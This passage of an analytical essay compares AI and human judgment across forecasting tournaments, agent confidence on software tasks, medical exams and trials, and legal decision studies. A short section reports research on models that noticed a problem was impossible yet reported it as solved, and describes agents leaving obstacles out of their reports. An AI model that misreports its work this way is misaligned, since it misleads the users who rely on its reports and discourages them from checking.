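On a single try, the best models were already ahead of these raters. That is striking because the selection kept questions that most raters got right and that some model got wrong, and both criteria favoured people. Still, four raters are a tiny sample, and they may not have been trying very hard.

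How people would do on whole families depends on how their errors cluster. If a person with 90.8% accuracy made errors at random, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 21%. If the person gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, but errors on the four questions were independent, the chance would be 0.908⁴, or 68%. The pass rate would approach 91% only if all the errors fell in the same few families. The last two cases are probably more realistic than the first, but even then a typical rater would not pass more families than Astra.

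The test would be awkward to run on people because a person who has just counted the mugs will remember the answer, whereas a model starts each attempt afresh. Researchers would have to space the attempts weeks apart, or drop the exact repeats and use only the variants. Until someone does this, the 85.8% shows that models are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest, but not that they are less consistent than people.

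### Confidence during a task

Someone supervising an agent also needs to know when it is heading for failure. Barkan and colleagues found widespread overconfidence in experiments with single programming tasks and paid jobs. They also tested longer work, giving ten models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. It had up to 70 calls per task, which was nearly always enough.

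Most models' estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, though the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step.

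The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence initially rose faster on the tasks they would go on to solve than on the others, but the gap later closed. A hypothetical model solves 60% of its tasks and starts each one 70% confident of success. Halfway through, it is 90% confident on the tasks it will solve and 75% on those it won't, so its lower confidence is a useful warning of failure. By the end, it is 95% confident on all of them, and its confidence no longer helps identify failures. Its overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 24 and then 35.

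One possible reason is that an agent's own activity looks like progress. An agent can find the right file, change some code and see a test pass on the way to a wrong solution. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that the timing of the question matters, because several Sonnet models told successes from failures much better once they looked back at their submitted work.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers. When choosing which paid jobs to take, the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but the models chose badly because those estimates were too high.

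The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had no human baseline. Barkan and colleagues explain that paying programmers to do such long tasks would have cost far too much. They suggest that the most informative comparison would be with the small minority of people who are well calibrated.

### Noticing a problem without reporting it

An agent can also detect a failure and not report it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* mainly found that models sometimes noticed that a problem had no solution but reported it as solved anyway. For the user, this is as bad as not noticing, and perhaps worse, because a report that looks finished discourages checking. Better self-knowledge would not fix this, since the model already has the information the user needs.

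Leaving an obstacle out of a report can mislead just as badly. Suppose someone asks an agent to total a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. An agent that totals the other eleven months and reports that March is missing has done a useful job. If it gives the same total without mentioning March, every figure in its working may be correct, but the reader will wrongly believe the total covers the whole year. A test that checks each claim against the files could miss this omission.

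## Forecasting as a test of judgment

Forecasting is an unusually clean test of judgment. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall by June has to estimate a probability from information that doesn't settle the question. Once the outcome is known, that probability can be graded with the Brier score or a similar rule.

The answer to a question about a future event can't be in a model's training data. Researchers lose this advantage when they *backtest*, or ask a model about events that are already over. The model may have seen the outcome in training, or may find it on a web page updated afterwards. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, casts doubt on several claims of human-level forecasting for this reason. One claim rests on a model that narrowly beat a crowd of people on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 to their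 0.0952. The model did so only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd, and the result didn't hold up on other questions.

Forecasting also allows AI to be compared with people known to be good at the task. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting testable predictions from political and economic experts. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group with real skill, whom he called superforecasters. They are a much more demanding human baseline than the online volunteers in most studies of confidence.

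### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs the best direct comparison of human and AI forecasters. It matches a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the platform, against a team of ten bots. Each bot is a program that uses one or more language models to research questions and submit forecasts.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament of early 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see the professionals' answers. For the team to compare with the professionals, Metaculus picked ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared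 questions couldn't affect the choice. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

For those questions, the bots' score against the professionals is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

If the professionals give an event a 90% chance and the bots give it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9) = −11.8 when it happens. When it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1) = +69.3, because they gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as the professionals did. If 90% is correct, the bots lose 3.7 points per question on average. Scores on single questions vary by much more than that, so the average is still quite uncertain even after a hundred questions.

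| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its confidence interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. If the tournament were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from the results would contain the true average. When an interval includes zero, the results can't show which team is better.

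The bots' scores had no clear trend over the first four seasons. Metaculus pointed out in 2025 that their true score could have been −15 throughout, since all four intervals include that figure. But by spring 2026 the bots had gained on the professionals. The interval for that season lies entirely above the one for April to June 2025, and the change of nearly 19 points is about four times its standard error.

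It is less certain that they have caught up. The summer interval is consistent with a true lead of about six points for either team, which is more than half the gap in late 2024.

Some of the bots' decline in early 2025 was due to a change in the questions. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and bots were poor at the multiple-choice and numerical ones that Metaculus then added. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in April to June 2025 and −2.5 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus. The professionals they were compared with had also been getting better at working as a team.

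The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but that doesn't mean they had a comfortable lead, because a few large wins can cancel many small ones. In the example above, the professionals would outscore the bots every time the event happened, yet the two sides would tie overall if such events happened about 85% of the time. Many of the bots' wins in spring were by larger margins.

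When forecasters were ranked individually, the professionals did better for longer. All ten beat every bot in mid-2025, nine did in spring 2026 and four did that summer. Individual rankings are noisier than team scores, and the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each already had some of the benefit of a team. Pooling forecasts helped the bots too. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals. But including weak bots hurt, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

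The professionals were also free to use AI, so the Metaculus series can't show how well they would forecast without it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. When Metaculus asked the professionals in 2025, they said learning to work together had helped them more than AI had.

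The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and AI systems, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that no AI had won before.

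The result is impressive, but with only fifty questions, luck plays a large part. Answering more questions also helps, and a bot can easily answer all of them, whereas only about 50 of the roughly 1,130 people in the spring Cup forecast on more than three quarters. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares Cup results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has good reason to promote them.

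### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (Tetlock is its president), has far more questions than Metaculus but a weaker human comparison. Each round has 250 *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and 250 *dataset questions*, which a program generates from series such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics. ForecastBench has run new rounds since 2024, but the superforecasters took part in only one, in July of that year.

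In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. Models' scores had improved by 0.015 in a year, so a linear extrapolation put parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

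Parity seems to have come early in that range. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored below the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as them would fall at least that far short by chance 41% of the time. The figure was 14–16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is also consistent with those systems being somewhat less accurate than the superforecasters.

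All these comparisons depend on an adjustment for difficulty, since the superforecasters and the newest systems have no questions in common. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, sets out how the adjustment works for market questions:

1. Take the market's squared error, (price − outcome)², using the price on the day the forecast is due.
2. Subtract it from the forecaster's squared error on the same question.
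3. Average the differences. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market.
4. Add the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.
5. Convert that figure, B, into the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √B).

If the market gives an event a 70% chance, a forecaster gives it 80% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09 and the forecaster's is 0.04. The forecaster's error minus the market's is −0.05. If the event doesn't happen, the difference is 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15.

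On the Brier Index, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. With the figures of August 2026, the last steps for market questions are:

| | Superforecasters | Cassi |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the market | −0.0173 | −0.0220 |
| After adding the pool average, 0.0769 | 0.0596 | 0.0549 |
| Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from the forecasters' scores. The usual method, two-way fixed effects, treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general error and the question's difficulty. Suppose Ada has a squared error of 0.10 on question 1 and 0.20 on question 2, while Bo has 0.15 on question 2 and 0.25 on question 3. Question 2 is then 0.10 harder than question 1, and question 3 is 0.10 harder than question 2, so Ada would have scored about 0.30 on question 3. If Cy answered only question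 3 and scored 0.28, Cy is slightly better than Ada, although they never answered the same question.

The adjustment works only if a hard question is about equally hard for everyone. The chain of comparisons also gets longer as the human forecasts age, and the Institute warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. In its simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. That is a good reason to adjust the scores, but a simulation can't show that questions from 2024 and 2026 differ only in difficulty.

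The fourth step can also mislead readers. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The pool average had risen by 37% because the newer questions were harder for markets to predict.

Ratios between scores shift for the same reason. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With August's pool average, the same forecasts would make it about 33% larger. The difference between two forecasters' adjusted scores is more trustworthy than their ratio or the scores themselves.

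### Are the superforecasters of 2024 a fair opponent?

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its *Not So Fast* makes several good points. It objects that the human score is a snapshot from July 2024 of people working largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. They also had many questions and little time. About eight people answered each question, while a basic paid project has at least 16.

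The Institute acknowledges that the human score is old and has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in his October column that those forecasts were still being gathered. Good Judgment expects that a round in the same format would only produce a newer score that would also go out of date. It wants people to work in teams and revise their forecasts, on questions that decision-makers have chosen.

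The Metaculus tournaments already meet part of this objection, because the professionals there discuss the same questions as the bots in the same week. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading every contest by a large margin, which was true of the results then available. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported the spring result in September, and the margin was no longer large. Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment's superforecasters, but two quite different designs now point to rough parity, so the old human score is less likely to explain that parity.

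Good Judgment also argues that many ForecastBench questions reward access to data more than judgment. A model can look up decades of temperatures or share prices in seconds, and developers have had two years to study the templates for the dataset questions. The Institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions and puts more weight on market questions, where Cassi has moved ahead. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are dataset questions too, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Scoring these separately from questions about, say, a coalition negotiation would test the objection.

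De Neufville sees less of a contrast between data and judgment. He argues that people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, a model can reach a superforecaster's score with more research and worse judgment. That doesn't matter to someone who just needs a probability, but it makes a forecasting score an imperfect measure of judgment, especially for problems where more research wouldn't help.

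Another complaint is that, given enough entries, some system will pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to one of the Institute's surveys who expected this. Something similar did happen in 2026. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, and by mid-April three of them had dropped below.

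The Institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard, which reduces such flukes. By July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. The possibility of luck also weakens a claim of superiority more than a claim of parity, because a few lucky questions can put a system ahead of the superforecasters only if it was already close. The Institute says its results fit parity better than a lead.

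### Copying the market

ForecastBench's main weakness as a test of judgment is that forecasters can see the market's estimate. Each market question comes with its price from ten days before the forecast is due. The Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Markets are fairly accurate, so a forecaster can score fairly well by copying their prices without using any judgment.

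Dominus calculated how well a forecaster could score on market questions by copying the market price. In August 2026, submitting the price shown would have given a Brier Index of 70.9, and looking up the live price on the due date would have given 72.3. About three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below 70.9.

Without the market price, the Institute's own test models had a median score of 51.5, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they reached 68.1, still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

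The superforecasters also saw the market price, and one wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed about right. The adjustment subtracts the market's own error, so a forecaster gets credit only for improving on the price. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, both well above what a forecaster could get by copying the price, so copying can't explain how Cassi matched them.

Cassi does use the price, however. In the version that Bastani and colleagues describe, it first makes its own forecast, then compares that forecast with the price and lets a model reconsider if the two differ widely. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. Good human forecasters do much the same, and knowing when to defer to a crowd is part of judgment.

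Whether anyone reliably beats the market is less clear. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, two entries looked significantly better, Cassi and the superforecasters. Chance would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries whose results were compatible with matching the market exactly.

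Dominus argues that both should be read without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were chosen for the comparison before any question had an answer. The argument is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled it out for topping the leaderboard, and the later test used many of the same results. Cassi's apparent edge over the market (p = 0.004) is therefore probably exaggerated.

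Forecasters also had little room to show judgment on half of the market questions, because the price was already within five points of 0% or 100%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

*Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test of one such case, the US Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. An AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a cut a 100% chance and market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. They were right, but the gain was tiny, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier penalty of only 0.0064. It would take many such decisions to tell whether superforecasters have better judgment or are just more willing to make extreme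 forecasts.

### A model and the system built around it

Most of the AI forecasters that have caught up with people are systems with a *scaffold*, rather than plain chatbots. A scaffold is a program that splits up the question, runs searches, calls one or more models repeatedly and combines the answers. Harford reports that the best such systems scored 68.8 on the overall Brier Index, against 68.9 for the superforecasters. Ordinary language models scored just over 61, slightly below the 62.8 of an ordinary person.

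Part of that difference comes from access to current news, which any chatbot with web search has but the ordinary models on ForecastBench don't. Simple scaffolds can also work well. In January, xAI's entry only gave Grok its standard search and coding tools and averaged eight forecasts, yet it tied with Cassi's more elaborate entry.

Metaculus gives a fairer comparison by running its own simple bots. Each one searches for news, uses the same short prompt, forecasts five times and combines the results. One came first in early 2025 and another came second that spring. The best placed 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The bots' models had kept improving, but other people had learned to build better systems around models. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten spring bots.

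*AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold adds 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Better models were improving simple bots by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold helps about as much as 6 to 12 months of model progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems and expects them to match top forecasters by the end of 2026. Longer reasoning has also helped. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one.

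Part of what a scaffold can add is calibration. One common method, Platt scaling, adjusts a forecast p to a new value p′ using two numbers, a and b, fitted to past results:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and a forecast of 50% stays the same, which would suit a systematically overconfident model. A b above 1 moves forecasts away from 50% instead. When Metaculus applied the method to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. That is about the same as the gap between the best models and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in January 2026, though the questions were different. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that its models were already calibrated well enough to need no correction.

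So an ordinary chatbot's estimate of the chance of a recession may not be as good as the winning system's.

### Forecasts that tournaments rarely test

Tournaments favour questions that will have a clear answer soon. ForecastBench includes questions about events ten years away, but those that have resolved are mostly short-term, and all are yes-or-no questions. Nobody yet knows whether the systems that match superforecasters over a few weeks would match them over a decade.

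People making decisions often need *conditional* forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if the central bank cuts interest rates. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought models had improved since, but still expected them to trail the best superforecasters.

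Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a decision would *cause*. Central banks tend to cut rates when they expect the economy to weaken, so recessions could be more likely after a cut even if cuts help prevent them. Nobody can rerun history without the cut, which makes causal forecasts hard to score. The Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, an open-source version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ.

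Both people and AI systems also struggle to forecast progress in AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise is weak evidence, since about one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated AI year after year, although some experts he consulted doubt that forecasters have a particular problem with AI.

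In a tournament, someone else chooses the questions. But a government worried about a neighbouring country has to decide whether to ask about troop movements, elections or grain prices before anyone can estimate a probability. Good Judgment found that in its trials, models wrote poor questions on complex topics. The models assumed data that didn't exist, left the criteria for an answer ambiguous, or missed the political context.

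Harford adds that much of the value of forecasting can come from doing it. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through what might happen. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who get their probabilities from a machine may miss that effect, even if the numbers are equally accurate.

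## Professional judgment in medicine, law and research

Few professional decisions can be scored as clearly as a forecast. If a doctor sends home a patient with chest pain and the patient is well a month later, the doctor may have been wise or lucky, and nobody can observe whether a night in hospital would have made a difference. A judge's ruling or a scientist's choice of what to study is even harder to score.

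When there is no answer key, researchers often compare a model's decisions with those of a panel of experts. This can show that the model's judgment matches the panel's, but not that it is better, because every disagreement lowers the model's score. Another option is to wait for an outcome, such as a patient's recovery. Outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but luck affects them so much that it can take thousands of cases to detect a difference in judgment. Researchers can also ask experts to choose between two answers without knowing who wrote them. A model can win this comparison, but the experts may be rewarding good prose, and they will miss any error they would have made themselves.

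### Scoring against a panel of doctors

Medical schools have an exam format for cases on which experts disagree, called the *script concordance test*. It asks how a new piece of information should change a diagnosis or a plan. Suppose a woman arrives at hospital with sudden breathlessness and the doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that she got off a long flight the day before. The candidate has to say how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. A panel of, say, 20 specialists has already answered, and

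credit for an answer = panellists who chose it / panellists who chose the most popular answer

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The panellists' own answers would average (4 × 0.4 + 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.76, so even a good specialist should expect to score well below 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) describes a real test for cancer doctors, on which students averaged 52, trainee specialists 71 and qualified specialists 77.

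A model that always gave the panel's most popular answer would score 100% and beat nearly every specialist, but this would show only that it can predict what specialists say. A model that was more accurate about clots than the panel could lose marks where its answers differed from theirs.

In practice, models have not come close to gaming the test. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). The 750 questions came from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. GPT-4o scored highest of the four models, with 63.6%. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published version, which appeared in 2025 and covers ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of those, with 67.8%. The models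 matched or beat the students on several of the sets, but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

The models lost many of their marks by overreacting. Reasoning models in particular chose −2 and +2 too often, and models often treated irrelevant new facts as relevant. In the example above, +2 still earns 0.6, but an extreme answer earns almost nothing if most of the panel thinks the fact is irrelevant. Reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since o3 is a reasoning model too, but o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o even though o1-preview usually does better on medical exams.

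All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Physicians on these panels often disagree with each other. For *ER-Reason* (2025), emergency physicians wrote similar questions from real hospital notes, and two attending physicians scored each step independently. They gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time, although their scores for the final diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.77. So they mostly agreed on which diagnoses were more likely, but much less on how far to adjust their estimates. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three physicians grade clinical answers, and compared each physician's grades with a reference based on the others. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.81 for whether an answer matched the right evidence to the case, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for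 whether it applied the evidence properly. With agreement that low, a large part of any gap between a model and a small panel could come from the choice of panellists.

### Diagnosing emergency patients

The best-known claim that models have overtaken doctors comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*. The researchers ran six experiments with o1-preview. In the strongest, the model and two attending physicians diagnosed the same emergency patients at several points during their care.

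*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, reports that at triage, when little information was available, the model was right 67% of the time and the physicians 50% and 55%. By admission, when the full test results were available, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The other five experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier publications, who had seen different cases and been marked by different graders. One of these experiments found a gap of 55 percentage points, which allenlimd reasonably argues can't be attributed to the model alone.

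Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes tests of 21 models, which were increasingly good at diagnosis with complete information but weak at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing. This finding and the triage result can both be true, because a model can do badly with little information by an absolute standard and still do better than doctors who have equally little. Only the emergency experiment measured the difference between models and doctors.

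Triage also involves more than naming the most likely disease. A doctor has to consider how bad it would be to miss an unlikely one, which is the same problem as choosing the penalty for a wrong answer. A doctor may be right to order a scan for a 5% chance of a clot, but a diagnostic accuracy score won't reflect that.

Blind raters have scored a model's written medical advice well above clinicians'. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared 144 answers from a model with 144 from clinicians, all to diabetes patients' questions about their glucose readings. Raters gave the model an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The largest differences were in empathy (1.06 points) and in how easy the advice was to act on (0.99). Raters flagged major safety concerns in three of 432 ratings on each side. The study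 is good evidence that the model explained things better, but its sample is too small to show whose advice was safer.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

A randomised trial can test whether decisions that look better also lead to healthier patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report one from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the clinics' record system with or without advice from a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. The trial's main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days.

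It failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the AI and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. If its patients were sicker than average, for example, that would make the AI look worse in the raw comparison. The trial didn't show a statistically significant benefit, and the researchers think any benefit is probably modest.

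Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits found that, with AI, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But about 98% of patients did well in both groups, and there was no clear change in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs. The officers may have written better notes without treating people much better, or they may have made better decisions that rarely changed the outcome because so few patients did badly.

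The trial compared officers with and without help, so it doesn't show how a model would do alone. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a review of 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert about the officer's notes. The experts rated 92% of these alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought their response was justified in only 28%. But the sample is biased against the officers because it includes only cases where the model raised a red alert. It leaves out visits where the officer was right and the model raised no alert, as well as mistakes that the model missed.

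The result also shows that the value of good advice depends on who receives it. Trained staff here often did not follow good advice, whereas people in the film-question experiments followed bad advice from a chatbot far too readily.

### Judges and a war crimes appeal

In law, researchers have given models and sitting judges the same case, in an experiment first run only on people. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) used a simulated appeal by a defendant in an international war crimes case. They made four versions of the case by varying whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

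Comparing decisions across the versions shows what drives them. If judges upheld an unsympathetic defendant's conviction 80% of the time and a sympathetic defendant's 50% of the time, whatever the precedent, sympathy would have an effect of 30 percentage points and precedent would have none. In the actual results, the decisions of 31 US federal judges were strongly associated with sympathy but not with precedent. The reverse was true for 91 students from elite law schools.

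In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and they couldn't get it to behave more like the judges by changing the prompt.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment. Judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

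In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, so the war crimes case does not show that judges generally follow their sympathies. But the law had little effect either. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) mention that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. According to a summary by Spamann and Klerman (2023), judges who should have applied a modern, flexible standard for choosing between two states' laws also tended to follow the older rule that the law of the place of the accident applies.

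### Is stricter rule-following better judgment?

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so anyone who thinks judges decide cases better than students has to rank the model below the judges.

The argument about students is weaker than it sounds. Judges may learn from experience when a rule gives a bad result, but they may also learn that nobody will stop them from favouring people they like, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. Sympathy for a likeable defendant is also a poor example of wise discretion, since a war criminal's personal qualities shouldn't affect an appeal about what the law says. Other influences on judges are even harder to defend. For example, Wills cites research in which the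 order of the evidence affected how legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases.

A better test of judgment is whether the decision-maker can weigh a rule against what is just in a particular case. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice, while the models, when told to decide by one, largely ignored the other. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained much more rigid than people.

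This result counts against the models more than the war crimes result does, because it suggests that they weren't following rules out of respect for the law. They seem to have applied whichever consideration the prompt mentioned and ignored the other. Someone who needs a quick, consistent reading of a clear rule might still prefer a model, since the models' decisions varied much less than people's, but people were better suited to cases where a rule gives an absurd result.

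Different models can still disagree, even if each is consistent. After studying advice about breaking contracts, Rizner concluded in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is now itself an exercise of legal judgment. If a court used one model for every case, all its rulings could lean the same way. Thirty-one judges with different leanings at least give the losing side a chance of a different view on appeal.

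These experiments show a difference in style, and only for models that developers have since replaced. They can't measure a gap in the quality of judgment because none of them can establish who was right.

### Sixteen law professors

Models do much better in blind comparisons. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American professors of contract law and collected 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask. The professors wrote short answers, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons between anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student.

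The 16 professors preferred a model's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time, and every one of them preferred the models overall. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues'. Individual professors' win rates against the models ranged from 3% to 51%, and the share of their answers flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to 40%. So the models did much better than the average professor and about as well as the best one.

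Style explains only part of the models' lead. The professors did tend to prefer longer answers, but when Salinas and colleagues predicted the winner from length, structure, tone and other features of style, the models won more often than predicted. The professors may also have put less effort into writing an answer for a study than they would for a student in their office, which would exaggerate the models' lead.

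Another of the study's arguments is that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, since they agreed with one another more than a common liking for AI answers would require. Here is a simple check. If two professors each pick the model 75% of the time, independently, they agree with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

Professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, such as whether a legal rule is a good one, which is clearly higher, and about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases, which is hardly higher. They may share a standard for a good answer about policy and a much looser one for applying the law to new facts.

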